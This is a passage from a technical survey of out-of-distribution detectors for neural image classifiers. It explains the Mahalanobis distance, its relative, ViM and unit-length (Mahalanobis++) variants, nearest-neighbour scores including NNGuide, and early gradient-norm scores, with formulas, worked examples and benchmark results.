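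The inverse covariance matrix scales each deviation relative to the class's usual spread in that direction. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, like many members of the class, while the second is four.

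All classes share one covariance matrix because a single class seldom has enough images to estimate its own. With 1,024 features, a covariance matrix has about 525,000 distinct entries, but ImageNet has only roughly 1,200 training images per class.

Lee and colleagues justify the method by linking it to softmax. Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Expanding the squared distance then gives a term $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$ that is identical for every class, so it cancels in the class probabilities. The remaining terms form a linear function of the features, which is what a classifier's last layer computes. The Mahalanobis score keeps the cancelled term, which carries much of the information about how far the input lies from all the classes together.

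A softmax layer works on features of any distribution, so its success doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues therefore checked whether the Gaussian model fits. Assigning each CIFAR or SVHN test image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the softmax classifier itself. This is good evidence about the position of the classes, but the model could still be wrong about how far familiar images usually fall from a class mean, which determines where a detector's threshold should be.

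Two additions produced much of the early success. The first changes the image slightly before scoring, as ODIN does, but in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class. The second computes means and covariances at several layers and sums the resulting scores, using weights from a logistic regression on validation samples. The figures below are for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as outliers.

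| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, neither addition | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis, altered image | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis, both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

Without the additions, the distance beat the top probability but not ODIN. Using several layers also worked poorly on an ImageNet classifier. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports an average AUROC of 86.6% with the last layer's features and only 56% with earlier layers included. Most later detectors use only the last layer's features, as do the results that follow.

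### Subtracting what all the classes share

The plain distance does worse on near-OOD inputs, for a reason that is easiest to see if one splits it into independent directions. Let $\lambda_d$ be the variance of the training features along direction $d$, and $l_d$ the input's deviation from the class mean along it. The squared distance is then a sum:

$$\sum_d \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

For familiar inputs, each direction adds 1 on average to the squared distance, whatever its variance. Suppose an outlier is four standard deviations out in one direction and looks normal in 511 others. The first direction adds 16 and the others add about 511 in total. Under the Gaussian model, that total has a standard deviation of about 32 across images, so the 16 is hard to detect.

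*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 with outliers from CIFAR-10. The outliers deviated more than familiar images in the 120 directions of largest variance. The two groups deviated by similar amounts in the remaining directions, which still made up a large part of the total Mahalanobis distance.

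Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features without regard to class. With $\text{MD}_c$ for the squared distance to class $c$ and $\text{MD}_0$ for the squared distance under the overall Gaussian, the score is

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_c\,\big(\text{MD}_c(x)-\text{MD}_0(x)\big)$$

Where the classes have similar means, the class Gaussians and the overall one nearly coincide, so their terms cancel. Where the classes differ, the overall Gaussian is much wider than any single class and the subtraction removes less. In a simulation with one informative direction among many uninformative ones, AUROC rose from 83% to 100%. The gains on real data were smaller, as these AUROC figures for networks trained from scratch show:

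| Training data → outliers | Top probability | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Genomic sequences, near-OOD | 66.5% | 53.1% | 69.0% |

On the genomic data, the plain distance's AUROC reached 66% early in training and fell to 53% by the end, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative distance improved as accuracy rose.

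The correction matters less once a large pretrained network has been fine-tuned on the task. For a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 93.1% for the corrected distance. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions. Directions with small variance can also be useful, and in one vision transformer studied by Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, they contributed most to detection.

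Subtracting the distance to the overall average can also remove useful information. An input that is extremely unusual in a direction the classes share is far from both every class and the overall average, so the two distances largely cancel. Müller and Hein's results for 44 ImageNet classifiers are consistent with this. The relative distance lowered the average FPR95 from 62.5% to 58.8% on near-OOD images but raised it from 29.1% to 30.5% on far-OOD images.

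### ViM: an extra logit for the unexplained part

Distance scores don't use the classifier's last layer. Output scores do, but they miss any feature information that the layer discards, which can be substantial. For example, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines information from the features and the logits.

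It first shifts the origin of the feature space so that the last layer's constant terms drop out. It then finds the directions in which the training features are largest, typically 512 or 1,000, which span the principal subspace. Any feature vector splits into a part inside this subspace and a part at right angles to it, called the residual, $r(x)$. Training images have small residuals because the subspace was fitted to them.

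The length of the residual becomes the logit of an imaginary "unfamiliar" class after multiplication by a constant $\alpha$:

$$z_0 = \alpha\,\|r(x)\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average maximum logit on training images}}{\text{average residual length on training images}}$$

The constant puts the new logit on the same scale as the real ones. Softmax over all the logits then yields a probability for the imaginary class. Wang and colleagues show that ranking inputs by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by the energy score minus the new logit. With the sign that makes familiar inputs score higher,

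$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log\sum_k\exp(z_k) - \alpha\,\|r(x)\|$$

Suppose two images both produce logits of 10, 4 and 3, and $\alpha$ is 2. Every output score is the same for both images. If their residuals have lengths of 4 and 8, their ViM scores are 10 − 2 × 4 = 2 and 10 − 2 × 8 = −6, and only the second image looks unfamiliar.

On BiT, a ResNet variant trained on ImageNet, ViM reached an average AUROC of 90.9% over four outlier datasets, against 86.6% for the Mahalanobis distance and 78.5% for energy. The improvement was greatest on surface textures, where FPR95 fell from 73.9% with energy to 4.7% with ViM. Textures also had the longest residuals, averaging 8.2. The plant photographs of iNaturalist had the shortest, averaging 4.7, and ViM's AUROC on them was below those of ReAct and another output-based method. On a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, ViM and the Mahalanobis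 distance performed almost equally, with average AUROCs of 96.2% and 96.0%.

### How the feature norm distorts the distance

Plain Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. Müller and Hein tested it on NINCO with two ImageNet classifiers. It accepted 31.3% of the outliers with a vision transformer that was 84.5% accurate, but 58.2% with SwinV2-B, a transformer that was 87.1% accurate.

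Müller and Hein traced the difference to the feature norm, the length of the feature vector. In many dimensions, vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution vary very little in length. For 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, nearly every vector has a length between 30 and 34, because large and small values average out. Müller and Hein drew artificial feature vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B, and the lengths of these vectors varied about as little as expected. The lengths of the real feature vectors varied much more, both within classes and from one class to another.

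The classes also had different spreads, so the shared covariance matrix was an average that fitted few of them. It was too narrow for classes with long, widely scattered feature vectors, so their ordinary members looked out-of-distribution, and too wide for classes with short vectors, so unfamiliar images could be mistaken for members. The score therefore depended on the feature vector's norm, and images with long vectors tended to be judged unfamiliar and those with short vectors familiar, whether or not they were.

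An experiment by Müller and Hein supports this explanation. They multiplied the SwinV2-B features of the outliers, the NINCO images, by a constant and left the ImageNet features unchanged. The detector accepted no outliers when the constant was two and all of them when it was one half. It also accepted all of them when the constant was zero, which turned every outlier into the same zero vector.

That last result follows from the way distances add up. A familiar image is never very close to its class mean, since each of 1,024 directions contributes about 1 to its squared distance, for a total of about 1,024. The zero vector only has to be closer than that to one class mean, and it is close enough to the mean of a class with short feature vectors.

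Some earlier detectors used the norm directly, on the premise that unfamiliar inputs have shorter feature vectors. In the networks that Müller and Hein examined, synthetic noise did tend to have short vectors, but natural outliers such as the NINCO images often had longer vectors than ImageNet images. The norm is therefore an unreliable sign of whether an input is familiar.

### Mahalanobis++ on 44 classifiers

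Müller and Hein's solution, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

Mahalanobis++ rescales each feature vector to length 1, so (3, 4), of length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). It does this to the training features before computing the class means and covariance from them, and to the features of each test input. The rest of the method is unchanged. Mahalanobis++ applies this step to networks trained without unit-length features, whereas some earlier detectors had combined such features with the Mahalanobis distance for networks trained with them.

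For SwinV2-B, rescaling cut FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, matching the vision transformer's result without rescaling. A measure of how far the class variances depart from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. False alarms were also spread more evenly across classes. At the 95% threshold, the wrongly rejected ImageNet images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes without rescaling and 728 with it. Random rejections would have come from about 920 classes, so some classes still had a disproportionate number.

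Mean FPR95 over all 44 classifiers fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Each figure is an average over five outlier datasets: NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a hand-checked set of 17,632 varied photographs that Wang and colleagues assembled. The table shows the percentage of outliers accepted, both on average and for five individual networks.

| Classifier | Mahalanobis | Relative | ViM | Mahalanobis++ | Relative, unit length |
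|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 41.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 26.7 | 30.6 |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" | 25.7 | 30.8 | 26.9 | 28.3 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg2" | 54.2 | 47.0 | 53.9 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-50, standard model | 49.5 | 62.5 | 53.1 | 52.0 | 70.4 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5 | 90.2 | 72.0 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| Average of 44 classifiers | 42.5 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 38.9 |

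Before rescaling, the three distance-based methods were only slightly ahead of GEN, the best of the output scores compared earlier, which averaged 43.6%. Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR95 of all the methods tested on 30 of the 44 networks. The average improvement was 7.6 points, but it would be about 6.6 without the contrastively trained ResNet-50, on which the plain distance failed almost completely.

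Rescaling made three networks worse. Two are the base and large vision transformers trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Their feature norms hardly vary and their class variances already match the shared matrix, so there was nothing to correct. Rescaling did help the smaller "augreg" transformers with the same pretraining. It also helped "augreg2", which starts from the same pretrained weights as the base model and differs only in its final training on ImageNet. A favourable feature space can evidently depend on details such as the learning rate, which were not chosen for outlier detection.

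The third exception is the standard ResNet-50, where the average combines two opposite effects. Rescaling reduced FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD images but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD images. In this network, the norm apparently helped to identify textures and other obvious outliers, and the rescaled detector could no longer use it.

Near-OOD detection remains poor even with the correction. Mahalanobis++ accepted 52.9% of near-OOD images on average, compared with 23.0% of far-OOD images. On SSB-hard, it accepted 62.0% with SwinV2-B, while the simple energy score accepted 47.8%.

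### Images that should be easy

Alongside NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues created 17 "unit tests", sets of synthetic images such as noise or plain black that any usable detector should flag. Mahalanobis detectors often fail to flag them. The feature norm may explain this. An image with little variation produces weak activations and hence a short feature vector, for which the plain distance is small, as it is for familiar images.

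Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. On three networks pretrained on larger datasets, rescaling eliminated every failure:

| Classifier | Failures with Mahalanobis | Failures with Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 5 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| SwinV2-B | 10 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP pretraining | 14 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Other networks did less well. Of the 39 for which Müller and Hein list results, 19 passed all the tests, up from 4. A ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K still failed 15 tests, down from 16, and DeiT3-B/16, a vision transformer, failed 15, up from 14. Short feature vectors thus explain many of the failures, but the feature vectors of some of these images also point in a direction that the classifier associates with a known class.

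### Requirements and later refinements

Mahalanobis scores require class labels and access to the training features, which the publisher of a pretrained model may not release. ViM does not need the labels. After setup, a Mahalanobis detector stores only the class means and the inverse covariance matrix, about two million numbers for 1,000 classes and 1,024 features. Nearest-neighbour detectors store individual training features.

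The inverse must also be numerically stable. If the training features hardly vary in some direction, dividing by the variance turns a small deviation into a large distance. With a variance of 0.00000001, a deviation of 0.01 adds 10,000 to the squared distance. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) adds 0.00001 to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, which would reduce that contribution to about 10.

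Several recent methods start from unit-length features and change another step. *MahaVar* (2026) also scores an input by how much its distances to the class means vary, since a familiar input should be close to one mean and far from the rest. For tissue images in drug-safety studies, *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) measures the distance to the mean of the class the network predicts, even if another mean is closer, which allows a separate threshold for each class. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix, and with a ResNet-18 it raised average AUROC on near-OOD images from 69% to 80%.

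Janiak and colleagues question whether unit length is the right choice for every network. They divide each feature vector $z$ by a power of its length:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^{\beta}}$$

An exponent of 0 leaves the features unchanged, and an exponent of 1 gives Mahalanobis++. At 0.5, vectors of length 100 and 400 become vectors of length 10 and 20, so differences in length shrink without disappearing. Negative exponents increase these differences. The best exponent varied by network and outlier dataset, and was sometimes negative.

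Janiak and colleagues choose the exponent from the geometry of the training features, without using outliers. They combine the number of directions in which the data vary locally with how quickly variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Across 12 transformers, mean FPR95 was 37.2% with the original features, 36.0% at unit length and 35.3% with the chosen exponent. Unit length raised FPR95 by about three points on two vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and the chosen exponent avoided nearly all of that increase on both. The average gain from unit length was 1.2 points, compared with 7.6 on Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers, so the gain depends heavily on the networks tested.

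## Nearest-neighbour comparison with training samples

A Mahalanobis detector stores a single average for each class, which can be misleading. If the training photographs of dogs fall into two groups, close-ups and distant dogs, the class average may lie between them, where there are no photographs. Sun and colleagues tested whether a trained network's features were normally distributed within each class, and the test rejected normality for every class. Their detector therefore stores the training features and classifies an input as in-distribution if enough of them lie close to it.

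### The algorithm

Setup takes one pass of the training set through the finished network. The detector divides each feature vector by its length and stores the result, $z_i = \phi(x_i)/\|\phi(x_i)\|_2$. It does not need the class labels. For a test input, it computes the unit-length vector $z$ in the same way, measures the Euclidean distance from $z$ to every stored vector, sorts the distances and takes the $k$-th smallest, $r_k$. The score is the negative of that distance:

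$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -r_k(x) = -\|z - z_{(k)}\|_2$$

Vectors of length 1 lie on a sphere, so the distance between two of them depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\|z - z_i\|_2 = 2\sin(\theta/2)$$

With two features, the sphere is a circle. A neighbour 10 degrees away is at a distance of 0.17, one 60 degrees away is at 1.0, and one on the opposite side is at 2, the largest possible distance. Some implementations, including the one in *MahaVar*, use the cosine of the angle instead, which gives the same ranking of inputs.

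*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) takes the threshold from the stored data as well. It computes each stored vector's $k$-th distance and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them, such as 95%, pass. This avoids the need for a separate set of ID inputs. But if the network trained on the same images, their vectors may lie closer together than those of new images, and a 95% threshold would then reject more than 5% of new ID inputs.

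### Choosing k and removing the length

Suppose the circle holds five stored vectors at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees and a stray one at 85 degrees. A test input at 30 degrees is 0.17 and 0.26 from its two nearest neighbours. A test input at 80 degrees is only 0.09 from the stray vector but 1.0 from the next. The input at 80 degrees therefore looks more familiar with $k = 1$, but the input at 30 degrees looks more familiar with $k = 2$.

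A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to individual odd images, but if $k$ is too large, the nearest neighbours include images from other classes. For example, with 500 stored images per class and $k = 600$, at least 100 of an input's nearest neighbours belong to classes other than its own.

Sun and colleagues set $k$ to 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The best $k$ for ImageNet fell to 10 when they stored only 1% of the features, so the choice depends on the size of the stored set. *MahaVar*, which also stores only a subset, uses $k = 3$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 1$ for CIFAR-100. Averaging the distances to the first $k$ neighbours worked about as well as using the distance to the $k$-th alone.

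Dividing each feature vector by its length matters far more. Without this step, FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 points higher. Familiar images tended to have longer feature vectors in this network, so their vectors can be far apart even when they point the same way. For example, a familiar image's vector of length 20 is 5 away from a stored vector of length 15 in the same direction, while an unfamiliar image's vector of length 3 is only 3 away from a stored vector of length 3 at an angle of 60 degrees. When all the vectors are scaled to length 1, these distances become 0 and 1, and the familiar image is the closer one.

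### Distance as an estimate of density

The $k$-th distance also indicates how densely the training data fill the space around an input. If $k$ of the $n$ stored vectors lie within $r_k$, that region holds a share $k/n$ of the data, and dividing by its size gives a density. On a sphere in $m$ dimensions, the size of a small region grows with the power $m-1$ of its radius:

$$\hat p_{\text{in}}(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z)^{m-1}}$$

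Here $c$ is a constant. On the circle, take $n = 100$ and $k = 5$. If the fifth neighbour is at a distance of 0.1, then 5% of the data occupy an arc about 0.2 long, so the estimated density is 0.25. If it is at a distance of 1.0, the arc is about 2.1 long and the estimated density is 0.024. Since $k$, $n$ and $c$ are the same for every input, ranking inputs from smallest to largest distance gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest estimated density.

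Sun and colleagues use this to relate their detector to the best possible decision rule. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test inputs are OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with features $z$ is ID is

$$p(\text{ID}\,|\,z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)+\varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(z)}$$

The theorem applies when outliers are equally likely anywhere outside the regions where ID data are dense, and never occur inside them. Wherever outliers can occur, $p_{\text{out}}$ is then constant, so the probability that an input is ID depends only on the ID density, which is estimated from $r_k$. A cut-off on this probability therefore corresponds to a cut-off on $r_k$. With a suitable threshold, the detector makes exactly the same decisions as Bayes' rule applied to the estimated densities.

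How close those decisions come to the true optimum depends on the accuracy of the estimate. The estimate becomes accurate only if $k$ grows with the stored set while $k/n$ shrinks towards zero. The theorem also makes the optimistic assumption that outliers spread evenly over the feature space and do not overlap with the training data. In the feature space of a cat-and-dog classifier, for example, foxes land near the dogs and possibly among them.

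### The original experiments

The table shows FPR95 as Sun and colleagues reported it in 2022, averaged over five outlier datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. In the rows with contrastive training, the Mahalanobis detector is SSD+, an earlier method designed for networks trained this way.

| Classifier | Top probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 57.67% | 38.02% | 37.94% | 29.15% |
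| The same, contrastive training | – | – | 16.52% | 11.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 66.95% | 58.41% | 87.43% | 54.68% |
| The same, contrastive training | – | – | 63.24% | 38.47% |

The nearest-neighbour detector's 24.77-point lead over SSD+ on ImageNet comes from a fair comparison, since both detectors used the same network. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, the Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on three of the five outlier datasets. For example, it accepted 9% of house numbers, while nearest neighbours accepted 28%. Its average was worse because it accepted 84% of the scenes from Places365 and 68% of another set of scenes.

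Without contrastive training, the nearest-neighbour method's ImageNet result is weaker than the average suggests. The method wrongly accepted only 11% of surface textures, compared with 54% for energy, but energy did better on the other three datasets and had a higher average AUROC (86.2% against 84.4%). The method's early reputation on ImageNet therefore came largely from results with contrastive networks. Müller and Hein later found that Mahalanobis++ outperformed it on many ImageNet models.

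### What contrastive training changes

Ordinary classifier training has to put each image on the correct side of the boundaries between classes. The members of a class can stay widely scattered, which leaves gaps where an unfamiliar image can land near some of them. Supervised contrastive training acts on the distances themselves. For image $i$ in a batch, with $P(i)$ the set of other images of its class, the loss is

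$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\ne i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_a/\tau)}$$

The vectors $u$ have unit length and come from a few extra layers on top of the features. Reducing the loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes the others away. At the temperature $\tau = 0.1$ that Sun and colleagues used, an image of another class 10 degrees away adds about 127 times as much to the denominator as one 60 degrees away, so the push is strongest between classes that are close. This produces compact, well-separated clusters, in which a familiar image has many near neighbours.

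The detector uses the features beneath the extra layers rather than the output of those layers, because this worked better on every outlier dataset. The contrastive network trained for 500 passes over the data and the ordinary one for 100, so the improvement from 29.15% to 11.07% is not due to the loss alone. The contrastive network also had higher classification accuracy, 95.1% against 94.2%.

### Memory and search time

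Storing ImageNet's 1.28 million training images as vectors of 2,048 numbers, at four bytes each, takes about 10 gigabytes, the same figure *CORE* (2026) gives for a full index. A Mahalanobis detector for the same features needs about 25 megabytes, and *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) notes that its memory use does not grow with the number of training images. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) stores features at half the usual precision, which halves the memory.

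An exact search compares the input with every stored vector, which takes about 2.6 billion multiplications for ImageNet. This is still fast with Faiss, a library for similarity search. Using it, Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image, including the classifier's own computation, compared with 7.0 for the top probability and 35.8 for their Mahalanobis detector.

Storing a random 1% of the features removed this small delay and reduced the stored set to about 100 megabytes. FPR95 stayed almost the same, at 54.3% instead of 54.7%. On the contrastive network, it rose from 38.5% to 39.2%.

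One can also choose the subset deliberately, as PatchCore, a detector of manufacturing defects, does by repeatedly adding the vector farthest from those already selected. *Federated Coreset Subsampling for Distributed Memory Banks* (2026) describes this procedure step by step. It covers the whole space with few vectors, but it selects outliers early. For example, if the stored points lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line and the selection starts at 0, it adds 10 next.

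That can worsen detection when the stored set is very small. *Geometry over Density* (2026) reports an AUROC of 80% on house numbers with this kind of selection and 95% with one that favours representative images. *LIBAD* (2026), a benchmark for defects in battery electrodes, found a similar advantage in favouring dense regions. Its detector did better with 5% of the candidate vectors than plain farthest-point selection with 20%, and took 13 milliseconds per electrode instead of 23.

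### NNGuide and other ways of weighting neighbours

Distance to the training data is a good guide far from the known classes and a poor one in the narrow gaps between them. A fox may be as close to the stored dogs as many dogs are. Output scores have the opposite problem, since they often fall near the boundary between two classes but can be high far away. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine the two in a method called NNGuide:

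$$S_{\text{NNGuide}}(x) = S_{\text{base}}(x)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}\cos(z_{(i)},z)$$

$S_{\text{base}}$ is an output score, normally energy, and $s_{(i)}$ is the same score for a stored training image. The sum runs over the $k$ images with the largest product of score and cosine similarity to the input, so an image with a high score can be chosen over a closer one. For example, suppose $k = 1$ and there are two stored images. A clear image of a dog has an energy score of 12 and a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the input, and a blurred one has 4 and 0.98. Their products are 10.8 and 3.9, so NNGuide uses the clear image. If the input's own energy score is 8, its final score is 8 × 10.8 = 86.4.

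Park and colleagues stored 1% of the training features and set $k$ to 10. The table gives FPR95 for ImageNet classifiers, averaged over five outlier datasets.

| Classifier | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% | 27.8% |
| MobileNet | 88.7% | 74.2% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 38.4% | 54.5% | 39.3% | 34.2% |
| RegNet-Y/16GF | 24.7% | 31.3% | 32.2% | 16.5% |

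Most of the gain comes from the confidence weights. On the ResNet-50, simply multiplying the energy and nearest-neighbour scores gave 33.5%, while using the weighted neighbours without the input's own energy score gave 30.3%. The method still depends on a reasonable output score and good features. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it improved on the energy score only slightly, from 66.3% to 64.6%.

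Other variants change which neighbours are used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) searches each class separately, using logits, and subtracts the average distance to the other classes from the smallest class distance. An input near a single class is then scored as more familiar than one equally far from all of them, but an image that resembles several known classes is also scored as less familiar. *OODD* (2025) adds a second store of probable outliers and updates it while the detector is running. Its results fluctuated more at the start when the store contained no outliers.

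### Street scenes and sounds

A single score for the whole image is of little use to a self-driving car, because an unfamiliar animal may occupy a small part of an ordinary street. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) compares each patch of the scene with 100,000 stored patch features and averages the distances to the three nearest. It reports average precision, roughly the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous, averaged over thresholds.

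With a vision transformer, this rose from 56% for energy to 79% for nearest neighbours on photographs of unusual road scenes. With a ResNet-50, nearest neighbours reached 28%, slightly below energy's 29%. Adding the two scores improved results for both networks. Very small objects remained difficult to detect because one transformer patch covers many pixels.

Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the method on sound. For a network trained on coughs, sneezes and other vocal sounds, the method's mean FPR95 was 43.9%, compared with 61.8% for GradNorm and 64.4% for the top probability. For a network trained on English keywords, its FPR95 was 2.6% on recordings of emotional speech but 39.4% on Spanish keywords, which are much closer to the training task. An operator can also listen to the training clips nearest to a flagged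 one. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) applies the same kind of search to software code, where different projects and types of flaw form many separate groups.

### Dependence on the encoder and the stored data

The quality of the encoder, the part of the network that produces the features, limits how well the score can work. Sun and colleagues and, later, Park and colleagues tested the score on a ViT-B/16 vision transformer, with conflicting results. In the earlier test, the nearest-neighbour score beat the Mahalanobis distance on all four outlier datasets. On the iNaturalist plants, for example, it accepted 7% of the outliers, against 18% for the Mahalanobis distance. In the later test, the nearest-neighbour score did worse, accepting 54.5% of outliers on average, against 39.3% for the Mahalanobis distance.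 The outlier datasets differed slightly, but a gap this wide suggests that the training of the two networks mattered, as it did for the Mahalanobis detectors.

The detector may also reject rare but legitimate inputs. Suppose 20 of the ImageNet training photographs show dogs from an unusual angle. With $k = 1{,}000$, at least 980 of the neighbours of a new photograph from that angle must show something else, so the $k$-th distance may be large and the detector may reject a dog that the classifier would have recognised. A detector that stores only a random 1% of the training samples will probably keep none of the 20. Preferring samples from dense regions, as *LIBAD* does, probably makes the problem worse.

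A smaller $k$ would make the detector more likely to accept these dogs, but also more likely to accept objects that don't belong in the training set. If the 20 photographs showed such an object, a detector with $k = 1$ would accept new images of it, whereas one with $k = 1{,}000$ would hardly be affected. The distances alone can't distinguish these photographs from those of the rare dogs, so somebody has to inspect the data.

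Wrong labels harm nearest-neighbour detection during training, by degrading the features the network learns. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, many of them trained on incorrect labels. With careless human labels for CIFAR-10, 40% of them wrong, the best AUROC for nearest neighbours fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. The best AUROC for the top probability fell further, from 91.3% to 82.5%. Detectors that measure distances between features generally handled wrong labels best.

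*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025) found that FPR95 for nearest neighbours rose from 21% with clean CIFAR-10 labels to 50% when half the labels were random errors. The paper's training method corrects the loss for likely label errors and encourages features to form compact groups, and it reduced FPR95 to 27%.

### Many dimensions

Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2023) illustrates this with 50,000 points scattered at random in a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that contains ten of the points on average needs sides of length 0.9958, nearly the full width of the larger cube, so the ten nearest neighbours are hardly nearer than the other points.

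The bound on the error of the density estimate contains the term $(k/n)^{1/m}$. For CIFAR-10, with $k = 50$, $n = 50{,}000$ and $m = 512$, this term equals 0.987, and storing a million times as many images would lower it only to 0.960. The bound therefore guarantees very little with these values.

Nearest-neighbour comparison works because real features cluster and vary in far fewer directions than the feature vector has dimensions. Galesso and colleagues found that neighbour distances in their networks separated familiar from unfamiliar patches. Reducing the number of dimensions improved detection with a ConvNeXt but not with a vision transformer.

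Ghosal and colleagues instead train the network to use only the most relevant features for each class. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, this cut the FPR95 of nearest neighbours from 47.2% to 31.3% without reducing classification accuracy. The benefit may overlap with that of contrastive training, since Al Azad and Ibrahim measured an FPR95 of 22.6% for this method on clean CIFAR-10 labels and 21.1% for nearest neighbours on a contrastive network.

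## The size of the gradient as a signal

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors need access to the training data, but a gradient score needs only the trained classifier and a substitute for the missing label. The simplest gradient score is the size of the gradient. Some researchers who tried it expected unfamiliar inputs to give larger gradients, and others expected smaller ones.

### Two opposite expectations

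Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, expected unfamiliar images to produce larger gradients. During training, the weights change most when the prediction is far from the correct label. By the end, the network already fits images like those it has seen, so another such image should require only a small further change. An unfamiliar image should require a large one, because the network would have to learn new features to represent it. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, had already measured uncertainty by the size of the gradient, using the predicted class as the label.

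Lee and AlRegib instead use what they call a confounding label, which marks several classes as correct, or none. In their experiments, it marks every class. No image fits such a label, so even a clear photograph of a dog produces a gradient. They argue that the network only has to connect existing features to the label for the dog, but also has to learn new features for an unfamiliar image.

Their method records the squared length of the gradient separately for each set of weights or biases. A small two-layer network then learns to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images using these values. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the method detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 99.8%, compared with 97.1% for the Mahalanobis distance computed from several layers on an altered image. On shrunken ImageNet photographs, it reached 93.2%, compared with 99.7% for the Mahalanobis distance.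 These figures are optimistic because the small network trained on 40% of the gradients from the outlier dataset that also supplied the test images.

GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li (2021) introduced in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, is based on the opposite expectation. Its label gives every class the same probability. The prediction for a familiar image is usually confident, and therefore far from uniform, so comparing it with this label should produce a large gradient. If the prediction for an unfamiliar image is less confident, the gradient should be smaller.

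### The target label decides the direction

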